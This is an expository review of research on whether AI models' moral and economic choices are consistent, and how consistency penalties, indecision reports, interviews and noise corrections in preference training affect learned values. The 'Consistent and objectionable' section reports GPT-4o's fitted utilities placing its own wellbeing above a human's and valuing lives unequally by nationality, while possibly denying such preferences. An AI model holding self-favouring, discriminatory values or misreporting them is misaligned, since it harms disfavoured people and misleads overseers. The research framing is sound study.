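where p<sub>i</sub> is the model's probability for event i, x<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and b<sub>i</sub> is the stake, which is negative when the bettor sells tickets. The sizes of the stakes can add up to at most 1. In the example, the bettor does best by selling half a ticket of each kind, so L is 0.05. By a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, L is zero exactly when a single probability distribution fits all the answers. A model that answered 80 and 20 percent would pass even if most such kidneys fail.

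For budget choices, the model plays a role such as relief planner and divides a series of budgets at different prices. The penalty is 1 − CCEI. A model that chose like the relief donor described earlier, who sends more to whichever region is harder to reach, would get a penalty of 0.2.

Another test involves choices under uncertainty. Suppose exactly one of two regions will flood, and the planner buys insurance that pays out if a given region floods.

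| Price of cover (north, south) | Units bought (north, south) |
|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 4, 2 |
| 1, 1 | 5, 6 |

These choices satisfy GARP. But if each extra unit adds no more value than the one before, the first purchase makes sense only if the north is at least twice as likely to flood as the south, and the second only if the south is at least as likely to flood as the north, so no single set of beliefs fits both. The penalty here is 1 − 5/6, or about 0.17, because the conflict disappears once the test ignores differences no larger than the one between 5 and 6.

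### What the revision changed

The February version stated that the budget penalty is zero only if some utility function fits the choices. Andrews corrected this in August. Suppose a donor with a budget of 10 sends 6 tonnes north and 4 south when both prices are 1. When the southern price rises to 2 and the budget to 16, the donor sends 4 north and 6 south. The second bundle would have cost exactly 10 on the first occasion, and the first would have cost only 14 on the second, so the choices violate GARP. But even a tiny reduction in the first budget removes the contradiction, so the CCEI is 1 and the penalty is zero.

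Andrews proved that the problem almost never arises if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range, because exact ties then have zero probability. The proof also requires that the model spend its whole budget and make each choice without regard to earlier prices. The revision also adds a penalty for choices under uncertainty, with a proof that the penalty is zero exactly when a single set of beliefs and a single utility function of the standard kind fit the choices.

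These tests are appealing because they are exhaustive. If a model passes, no further test of the same answers can show that it violates that standard of rationality. Andrews recommends keeping the model in one role during each test, since its answers as a forecaster needn't agree with its answers as a shopper, but counts conflicting answers to different descriptions of the same problem as a violation.

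Andrews ran no experiments, so we don't yet know whether the penalties would improve a model. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) describes a training method based on Dutch books as a way to fill this gap.

Andrews also says that even if a model satisfies all the axioms, its beliefs and goals "could be terrible", so the penalties can only supplement other tests and training. The choice of axioms matters too. The standard theory of choice under uncertainty rules out *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known risks over unknown ones. But a doctor who prefers an operation with a known failure rate to an untested one may be showing good judgement. A developer who wants a model to share that caution needs weaker axioms.

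### Do models have consistent moral opinions?

In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) used GARP to test 39 models in October 2024. Seror gave each model five moral statements, such as that it is acceptable to restrict people's autonomy if society benefits. The model first answered each one freely, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Then, in each of 160 rounds, it had to choose one of 100 ready-made sets of answers. A budget limited which sets could appear, so getting closer to the model's preferred answer on one statement meant moving further from its preferred answer on another.

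The CCEIs that Seror lists are low, ranging from 0.17 to 0.42, whereas Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on simple budgets with two goods. Seror's scores are low partly because a model's preferred set of answers might not have been among the 100 on offer. Seror therefore compared each model with 1,000 simulated participants who picked at random from the same options. Seven models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored higher than at least 95 percent of the simulated participants. If every model had answered at random, about two would have done so.

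Seror concludes that at least one model from each provider acted as if it had roughly stable moral preferences. This is weak evidence of a moral outlook. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B failed, but the tiny Llama 3.2 1B passed, even though it had answered 0 to every statement when free to choose. For five models, at least 96 percent of the random participants scored as high or higher. Several models always picked the first option, and one explained that its choice was random. Nearly all the ideal answers Seror estimated for the seven models that passed were close to the middle of the scale, where random answers would probably average out too.

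### Do models rank moral values?

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories and asked which described the worse wrong. Each story described a violation of one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Comparing every principle with every other takes 21 questions, and the researchers tested whether each model's 21 answers fitted a ranking of the principles.

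They repeated the test with six sets of stories, from the most to the least severe, and showed each pair in both orders. That gave 12 sets of answers for each of the five models, or 60 in all. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all without extended reasoning. They didn't need to repeat questions, because they could read the probability that each model assigned to each answer.

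| Pattern tested | Requirement | Sets that passed (of 60) | GPT-5.2 (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking | The model favours the higher-ranked principle with a probability of at least 50% in every pair. | 36 | 10 |
| One firm ranking | The probability is at least 90% in every pair. | 8 | 6 |
| A mixture of rankings | The answers could come from drawing a ranking at random for each question. | 13 | 5 |

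The mixture test allows for someone whose priorities change from day to day. Such a person can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These answers fail the single-ranking test but can pass the mixture test.

Thirty-six out of 60 is far more than luck would produce. If a coin toss decided each of the 21 pairs, the answers would form a ranking about once in 416 attempts. But a model can produce a ranking without weighing moral principles. The stories about physical harm were rated more severe than those about disloyalty in every set, so a model that judged only severity could produce one. So could a model that preferred the first story on the page, if the questions always listed the principles in the same order.

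Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the violations of a ranking, in 26 of 30 cases, which gives some support to that second explanation. In one set, Grok ranked physical care first, followed by sanctity, liberty, fairness, authority, emotional care and loyalty. With the stories swapped, the ranking almost reversed, and physical care fell to sixth place.

These problems largely disappeared when the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets of answers. Four of the five models then had a ranking, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people do. Wasson and colleagues call this an artefact of averaging, since the average rankings didn't match the rankings in the individual sets. That may be too harsh, because averaging over both orders is the usual way to remove a position bias. What remains could be a real but weak preference. Even so, a hospital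 that asks the model once would still get the biased answer.

Naming an ethical theory in the prompt doesn't guarantee consistency either. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) named one theory in the prompt, such as utilitarianism, and asked three small open models about the same scenario in three ways. They then translated the replies into formal logic. In some scenarios, up to 78 percent of the comparisons between replies contained a contradiction. But the three questions raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the differences may have been justified.

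### Consistent and objectionable

Models can look much more consistent on broader questions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. The pairs came from a list of 500 possible events, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers would make 25 percent circular. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability, as expected utility theory requires.

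The researchers then used the fitted utilities to calculate how many lives in one country a model treated as equal to one life in another. For GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. Its utilities also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the same model might answer that it has no such preferences.

This kind of consistency is worse than randomness for the patients it disfavors. A model that chose at random would give an American and a Japanese patient the same chance of a kidney. One that reliably applied these exchange rates would nearly always pass over the American, and making it more consistent would remove the occasional exceptions.

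Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, dispute how consistent the models are. They argue that a utility function fitted to a fixed list of choices proves little unless it also predicts new ones. They took 100 of the original statements and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A series might run from a charity saving ten people to the same charity saving ten thousand. They then asked the models to choose between each version and 30 other statements, repeating each question 20 times. If a model's preferences are consistent, improving an option should never make the model choose it less often.

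| Model | Series in order, without reasoning | Series in order, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 72% | 74% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 80% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |

The average over all 16 model configurations was 59.5 percent. But when asked to compare two versions of the same statement directly, the models picked the better one 97 percent of the time. The models could identify an improvement, but it often didn't affect their choice between the improved option and something else.

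The test counts even a fall from 10 choices out of 20 to 9 as a failure, although most of the curves rose overall. But a model whose choices didn't change at all with the improvements would pass, because a flat line never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score in the table but was the least likely configuration to show a clear upward trend. The lack of a trend can be reasonable if the other option is far better or worse than all seven versions, but it means that a high score doesn't always show sensitivity to what is at stake.

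In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models' choices satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Models of different families and sizes satisfied them more often when they reasoned before answering, and tended to choose the option with the highest expected payoff. The small model Qwen3-4B still strongly preferred known risks to unknown ones.

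The researchers also told that model to imagine feeling an emotion. When told to imagine fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. The prompt changed most of its choices between safe and risky options, but its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. A developer relying on such a consistency score would therefore have little warning that a model's priorities had changed.

### Why consistency is still worth having

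A hospital needs to know how a model will treat patients it hasn't seen yet. Ajayi and colleagues argue that nobody can trust an agent whose choices in one situation don't help predict its choices in another, even if each choice looks acceptable. A predictable model may still make bad choices, but the hospital can find that out before using it.

An inconsistent model can also be manipulated. A doctor who noticed that the model favoured whichever patient came first on the page could get a kidney for their own patient by listing them first. Andrews cites work showing that incoherent models can be exploited through *money pumps*, sequences of trades in which each trade looks acceptable but together they leave the model worse off.

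Consistent preferences are also easier to inspect and correct. Mazeika and colleagues could calculate GPT-4o's exchange rates only because its choices fitted a utility function well enough. They then retrained a model on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members were based on US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations it wasn't trained on. Andrews sees testing for consistency and examining goals as complementary, with the consistency test coming first.

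### Does rationality require the axioms?

Some writers on AI safety go further and argue that advanced AI systems will come to maximise expected utility, because any agent that doesn't can end up worse off, by its own standards, than it could have been. If they are right, training a model to satisfy the axioms would only speed up a change that would happen anyway.

No theorem establishes this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links the axioms to expected utility, but it doesn't show whether violating them leaves an agent worse off. De Finetti's theorem does involve guaranteed losses, but it restricts an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. Money-pump arguments apply to preferences but need further assumptions about how the agent chooses.

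Of those assumptions, completeness is the easiest to reject. Suppose a doctor cannot rank giving a kidney to Patient A against giving it to Patient B. She would rather operate on A today than tomorrow, but a day's delay isn't enough to make her prefer B. If she were indifferent between the patients, the delay would make her prefer B. She might agree to switch from A today to B, and then from B to A tomorrow. Each switch is acceptable to her, but she ends up with a plan she considers worse than her original one.

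She can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, she can switch to B but must then stay with B. If she knows which choices are coming and her firm preferences are transitive, the rule never requires her to act against a preference, so she can keep refusing to rank the two patients without being exploited. The usual money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also depend on completeness, so they don't show what she must do either.

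The defence works only if the agent has a record of the options it turned down. A model that answers each question in a new conversation has no such record, so a hospital would have to keep one and give it to the model.

### When no ranking fits every principle

Sometimes people's firmest moral judgements can't all fit into one ranking. Philosophers have found many such cases in population ethics, which deals with choices that affect how many people will exist. Derek Parfit's *mere addition paradox* compares three worlds. The numbers here are only an illustration.

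| World | People | Wellbeing of each person |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1,000 | 100 |
| Y | The same 1,000, plus 100,000 others | 101 for the first group, 1 for the others |
| Z | 101,000 | 2 |

Y seems at least as good as X, because the original people are better off and the others have lives worth living. Z seems better than Y, because it has slightly more total wellbeing and no inequality. But many people are sure that X is better than Z, where everyone's life is barely worth living, so the three judgements form a cycle.

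In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should therefore not have a single objective that ranks every outcome. Learning the objective from people doesn't avoid the problem, because their pairwise choices will be circular in the same way. A model trained to be consistent would have to give up one of the three judgements, possibly without anyone having decided which.

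Eckersley suggests leaving some pairs unranked instead, and proves that at least two comparisons in the circle must be uncertain. If only the comparison between X and Z were uncertain, and the model ranked Z at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as X, then by transitivity it would have to rank Z at least as high as X. When the model reaches an unranked pair, it could ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option.

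One could instead accept a surprising conclusion, and Eckersley cites Huemer's defence of preferring worlds like Z. But Eckersley argues that building one answer into a system would be irresponsible while people disagree so much. The theorems don't apply directly to choosing which of two existing patients gets a kidney. Eckersley expects similar conflicts wherever a system must balance several goods, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, but offers less proof of this.

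### Losing a principle in training

The relief donor example shows how penalizing inconsistency could remove a principle. With a budget of 10 and prices of 2 and 1, the donor sends 4 tonnes to the region that costs more to reach and 2 to the other. Suppose a model has learned this rule from people, and a developer trains it to reduce its penalty of 0.2. The penalty falls steadily as the model moves supplies from the costlier region to the cheaper one, and reaches zero when each region gets 3.3 tonnes. The model now passes the consistency test, but it no longer gives extra help to people who are hard to reach.

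If the developer also rewards the total amount delivered, the model may even send all 10 tonnes to the cheaper region. That also passes, and the penalty does not favor either result.

Making a model consistent puts some principles at more risk than others. As Andrews notes, continuity rules nothing out when the list of options is finite, so a model that never takes back a promised kidney could pass any finite test. The principles most at risk are those that depend on something the test leaves out, as the donor's does, and those that involve refusing to rank options. Eckersley points out that existing systems treat a person who can't choose either as giving no information or as finding the options about equally good. If the person is torn between two duties, both interpretations are wrong, and a model trained on them may become consistent by ignoring the conflict.

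A developer could reduce this risk by penalising only inconsistencies that nobody would defend, such as when a model changes its answer after two stories swap places or the question is reworded. Wasson and colleagues distinguish these from changes in answer between mild and severe cases, which they leave to experts in ethics to judge. This narrower penalty would have applied to Grok's reversed ranking but not to the donor's rule.

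## What should be collected besides forced choices?

Surveys should let people decline to choose, ask at least some of them for their reasons, and put some questions to the same person more than once. Letting people decline helps separate a firm preference from a close call or a refusal to rank. Reasons can reveal a rule or a change of mind, and repeated questions measure how noisy a person's answers are. These additions take more time and money than correcting for noise during training, but the usual correction can erase a principle held by a minority.

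### Letting people flip a coin

Suppose 16 people must choose between two kidney patients, A and B, and A wins by 10 votes to 6. When the same people are also allowed to answer "undecided", 4 choose A, 5 choose B and 7 are undecided. If each undecided person counts as half a vote for each patient, B wins by 8.5 to 7.5, so the winner depends on what "undecided" means.

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested whether half-votes are a fair way to count. They asked two groups the same 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the other could flip a coin instead, and did so in 275 of their 930 answers.

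| Group and method of counting | Share of votes for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Had to choose | 83% |
| Could flip a coin, flips left out | 89% |
| Could flip a coin, each flip split between the patients | 77% |

Neither way of counting reproduces the forced answers. If the two groups were alike, people who would have liked to flip a coin must have chosen the more popular patient about 71 percent of the time when they had to choose. Many of them evidently leaned one way but didn't want that to decide the matter. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the statistical test counted answers rather than people, and each person gave 15.

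In one pair, the patients were identical except that A had three drinks a week and B had four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to A, but when they could flip a coin, most did. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the forced choices would score A far above B because of a difference that most people would rather ignore.

In a second study, 132 people each answered 40 questions with the coin available. Twenty-six never used it. For the other 106, the researchers compared five explanations of when people flip, along with some standard models.

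| The person flips when | People it fitted best |
|---|---|
| The patients' scores are close | 29 |
| Both patients score highly | 22 |
| The patients' scores are far apart | 11 |
| Both patients have low scores | 8 |
| Neither patient is clearly ahead on every feature | 0 |

A neural network fitted another 30 people best, but it typically predicted new answers slightly worse than random guessing, which suggests it had memorised the training answers. The explanations were also hard to tell apart. On new answers, the two most successful typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 43 or 44 percent, compared with 41 percent for a standard choice model and 33 percent for guessing among three options. The researchers included the rule about scores far apart only for completeness, and it is hard to say why it fitted anyone.

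When people can flip a coin instead of choosing a patient, it is hard to tell why they flipped from a single case, but their pattern of flips is more informative. Someone who flips when two patients seem equally deserving will flip on close pairs and choose a patient in the rest. Someone who thinks nobody has the right to rank patients will flip even when one patient is ahead on everything. The coin does not help with bias, since a person who confidently prefers the wrong patient has no reason to use it. People can also flip to avoid a difficult decision, and perhaps responsibility for it, as McElfresh and colleagues suggest some did.

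### How forced answers distort the weights

Flanigan and Si distinguish two reasons for being undecided: *indifference*, when hardly anything favours either patient, and *conflict*, when strong considerations favour each. Suppose a person gives waiting time and dependents a weight of 0.5 each, and both features run from 0 to 1. If patient A is ahead by 0.8 on waiting time and patient B by 0.6 on dependents, the case for A is 0.4 and the case for B is 0.3. The person is in conflict if the gap of 0.1 is too small a fraction of the total of 0.7 to decide the choice. If the two cases were 0.04 and 0.03, the gap would be the same fraction of the total, but the total would be so small that the person would be indifferent.

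In simulations with five features, the researchers forced undecided people to choose and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to their answers. How much harm the forcing did depended on how those people picked an answer.

| What an undecided person does | Average loss | Loss on the worst decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important feature that clearly favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
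| Picks the patient more like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Each loss is a share of the difference between the best and worst available choices. The average loss is small because the learned weights usually point in roughly the right direction even when their sizes are wrong. A hospital could tolerate this if it only wanted good typical decisions, but not if it published the weights as a statement of what people value, since the errors in the weights were 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. In 35 of 40 runs with the third habit, the learned weights leaned towards the respondent's own characteristics.

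Letting people report indecision avoids the distortion and can also speed up learning, because "I can't decide" is informative. In the earlier pair, A is ahead by 0.8 on waiting and B by 0.6 on dependents. If the weight on waiting is unknown, a choice of A shows only that it is above 0.43, ignoring noise. If people are in conflict whenever the two weighted advantages differ by less than a quarter of their sum, a report of conflict means the weight is between 0.31 and 0.56, a range less than half as wide.

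In one set of simulations, a learner that used such reports estimated the five weights with a total error below 0.05, on a scale that runs to 2, after about 25 questions. After 100 questions its error was 0.014. Forced choices gave an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though those simulated people followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Discarding the undecided answers gave an error of 0.34. Forced choices did best only when people were undecided about almost everything.

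Recording indecision will probably help less in real surveys than it did in the simulation. The simulated people never made a mistake when reporting indifference, whereas real people may say they are undecided to save effort. The learner also chose its questions for their value, and random questions might produce fewer useful reports of indecision.

Asking people whether they were indifferent or in conflict barely sped up learning. Their answers could still matter for what a system does afterwards. A hospital might let software settle a case when people are indifferent, but refer it to a committee when they are torn.

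### Asking for reasons

Keswani and colleagues interviewed twenty members of the American public about kidney allocation, asking them to imagine sitting on a hospital committee. Participants discussed which features should count, then talked through three pairs of patients. Flanigan and Si later searched the transcripts for hesitation, self-correction and other signs of indecision, and found that 18 of the 20 participants showed at least one.

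The interviews revealed reasons that the recorded choices leave out. Several participants favoured patients who had waited longer, some because a long wait suggested urgent need, some because of the suffering it involved, and others because they thought a queue should be fair. A weighted sum would treat these participants alike, yet their choices might differ if dialysis became safer, since a long wait would then be less urgent but skipping the queue would be no fairer.

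Participants also had different reasons for counting past drinking. Some thought it might predict damage to the new kidney, while others held patients responsible for their illness. Evidence that a patient had stopped drinking would address the first concern but not necessarily the second. A designer who wanted to keep medical predictions but exclude blame could not separate the two using choices alone.

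Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed the numbers. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because whether one child or two lost a parent, "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Some counted waiting time only once it reached five to ten years, a rule that came partly from the interviewers, who had told them that patients on dialysis live that long on average. One person put waiting time first but would make an exception for a newly listed patient with a year to live.

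Some participants changed their views during the interviews. One first called working hours irrelevant, then found them hard to ignore because they seemed to indicate quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". In a survey this would look like an inconsistency, but the interview shows what prompted it. Six people were unsure of some judgments, and some said that more information about the patients could change their answer. This suggests that missing details can also lead to contradictory data. If a profile doesn't give the ages of a patient's dependents, a person may imagine small children one day and teenagers another, and choose differently.

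Asking people for their reasons can even reveal a bias, if they suspect they have it. Some participants hoped AI would be more objective than they were, for example because they thought being parents made them favour patients with dependents.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that the usual linear models are hard to justify for moral decisions, but many participants who saw descriptions of five decision strategies said that giving each feature a weight matched their own thinking best, although they could not say what the weights were. The two-step model of Cousins and colleagues predicted real people's choices only slightly better than a weighted sum. The case for richer models therefore depends more on representing people's reasoning faithfully than on predicting their answers. Faithful representation mattered to at least one participant, who worried that AI systems "don't think like me".

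Interviews are expensive. Each participant received at least $20 and judged only three pairs, far too few to fit a model. People may also leave out considerations that influenced them, and many participants confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. The researchers suggest adding short discussions to ordinary surveys, which would cost less, though the self-reports could still be unreliable.

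### Showing people what the model inferred

An easier way to learn people's reasons is to guess them and let people correct the guesses. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) do this with a language model that lists reasons for and against the options in many sample choices, then condenses them into ten named dimensions. For everyday moral dilemmas, these included privacy, efficiency, social harmony and adherence to tradition. The method scores each option on every dimension, so it can fit a person's choices with ten weights instead of the thousands of numbers a language model uses to represent a text.

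In a test of the method, 450 people each made 20 choices about which of two actions was "more ethical or understandable". One group only made choices. After each choice, the other two groups saw what the model would infer from it about three of the dimensions. One of these groups could keep or remove each inference, and the other could change its strength on a five-level scale. Nobody wrote free comments. The fitting procedure then pulled each person's weights towards the ones their corrections implied. Another 449 people did the same with films.

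| Comparison | Change in accuracy, moral dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Adding "keep or remove" | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Adding the five-level scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Accuracy means how often the model correctly predicted choices it had not trained on. The small fall for films could easily be chance. Random dimensions are a weak baseline, but the named ones also did at least as well as ten dimensions picked to capture as much variation between the options as possible. Corrections helped less as the model saw more choices.

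In both experiments, and with both kinds of correction, people preferred the summaries of their values that included their corrections. They did so even for "keep or remove" corrections about films, which did not improve accuracy. They may have liked these summaries because they repeated what people had just told the model, so endorsement is weak evidence that a summary is right.

Predictive accuracy can mislead too. Someone who favours lighter drinkers out of habit, but thinks drinking shouldn't count, would remove that preference from a model that had inferred it. The corrected model would predict their choices less well, although it may represent their considered view better. To find out, a researcher would have to show the person the conflict and ask which side they stand by, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with lotteries.

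This method is best at detecting when a model has attributed a choice to the wrong feature, and it may also catch a bias that the person is willing to disown. It handles constraints poorly because people can correct only the dimensions that the language model proposed, and a five-level scale cannot express "never". A typical session on moral dilemmas takes only about 14 minutes, but a new topic needs a small pilot study to decide how much the corrections should change the weights.

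### Choosing the next question

People will answer only a limited number of questions, so researchers often use *active learning*, which picks each new question based on the earlier answers. One version keeps many sets of weights that fit those answers and asks about a pair of options, A and B, where some sets rank A higher and others rank B higher. Either answer then rules out many of the sets.

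Keswani and colleagues point out that active learning relies on stable preferences, a suitable model and limited noise. They tested it on simulated people whose priorities became simpler, became more complex or changed entirely partway through. With only a few features, the method that tracks many plausible weights recovered quickly and still beat random questions. When there were many features and the change was drastic, active learning did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse.

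The method uses old answers to choose new questions, so it can miss a change in a person's views. Suppose someone's first twenty answers show that dependents matter a great deal to them, and they then decide that dependents shouldn't matter at all. The method has already ruled out a weight of zero, so it keeps selecting questions that distinguish one large weight from another. Random questions would include some simple pairs that differ mainly in dependents, and the answers to those would reveal the change.

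A model of the wrong type causes similar trouble. For example, a person may care whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. A weighted sum fitted to this person's choices between patients with no dependents and patients with one will give weight to each dependent. It will then predict with high confidence that the person favors a patient with four dependents over an otherwise identical patient with one. An active learner skips pairs with such confident predictions, so it never collects the answer that would show the person regards these two patients as equal. In the simulations, active learning lost its advantage over random questions when the model was badly unsuited.

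Active learning still worked when people wavered over close calls, but when their priorities varied from one answer to the next, it beat random questions only if the variation was small. It therefore saves questions when the researcher already knows roughly how people decide, but it is poorly suited to finding out how they decide. A sensible compromise is to reserve some of the survey for random pairs and exact repeats. This saves fewer questions, but the repeats measure noise and the random pairs can reveal a change of mind or an unsuitable model.

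### Correcting for random flips

Developers who already have a large dataset of forced choices may prefer to handle errors during training. One way is to remove inconsistent annotators, but this risks losing people whose answers varied for good reasons. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) instead keeps every answer and changes the training loss. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the same correction works for reward models.

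The method assumes that each recorded answer is the opposite of the person's true preference with a fixed probability ε, whatever the question. The corrected penalty is

((1 − ε) × penalty for the recorded answer − ε × penalty for the opposite answer) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose a person truly prefers A, the model gives A a probability of 0.9, and the flip rate ε is 0.1. With a correct record, the ordinary penalty would be 0.105. The corrected penalty is −0.169 when the record is right and 2.577 when it has been flipped. Since 90 percent of records are right, the average is 0.9 × (−0.169) + 0.1 × 2.577 = 0.105, the same as with clean data. However, training needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as much data, which is 1.6 times as much at a flip rate of 0.1, 2.8 times at 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4.

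Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction by randomly flipping 40 percent of the preference labels used to train a small language model to write positive film reviews. Ordinary DPO reached an average positive-sentiment score of 0.88, and the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. This is convincing evidence that the correction works when labels are flipped at random.

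The correction can also keep random slips from weakening a moral rule that a model learns. For example, slips shrink the learned penalty for breaking a promise, even when everyone thinks the promise must be kept. The correction reverses this shrinkage if ε matches the rate of slips.

Now suppose people disagree about the promise. Of 100 people, 80 would take the kidney from A because B would gain far more from it, and 20 would keep the promise. If a share q of the answers favours B, the corrected penalty is lowest when the model's probability for B is

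(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With q = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, this equals 1. The model learns that everyone would break the promise.

| Training method | Learned probability of keeping the promise |
|---|---|
| No correction | 20% |
| Correction with ε = 0.1 | 12.5% |
| Correction with ε = 0.2 | 0% |
| Smoothing with ε = 0.2 | 32% |

Zero is the right result if the 20 answers were slips by people who meant to give B the kidney. But if they came from people who think promises must be kept, the correction has removed the effect of that principle. The formula gives the same result in both cases because the answers are split 80 to 20 either way. When the minority is smaller than ε, the corrected penalty has no minimum, so training keeps widening the gap between the scores until it is stopped.

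Smoothing, in the last row, adds a share of the opposite answer's penalty instead of subtracting it. *PORT* (2026) describes it as one of three common approaches to noisy preferences, along with filtering out suspect data and giving it less weight. Smoothing preserves the minority's answer, but only by moving every question closer to an even split, even when everyone agrees.

The noise rate ε is also hard to choose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that rates between 0.05 and 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. But people waver far more on hard kidney questions than on obvious ones, so no single rate suits both. Chowdhury and colleagues propose tuning ε by testing on answers kept out of training. Those would include answers from the same promise-keepers, so a good fit would not show whether they had made a mistake.

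Errors that follow a pattern can also defeat methods designed for noise. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a test in which researchers flipped labels to favour shorter replies. When they flipped 20 percent or more, Dr.DPO, which gives suspect pairs less weight, did worse than ordinary DPO. Moral biases and principles both follow patterns, so a dataset of ethical choices is more likely to resemble this test than the one with random flips.

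Recording who gave each answer and asking some people again would better distinguish slips from principles. Suppose the 100 people answer the promise question three times without remembering their earlier answers. If everyone slips 20 percent of the time, about one person will keep the promise all three times (0.2³ = 0.008). If instead a fifth of them keep it on principle, about 20 will. This requires three times as many answers, but the correction with ε = 0.2 already requires 2.8 times as much data as clean labels would.
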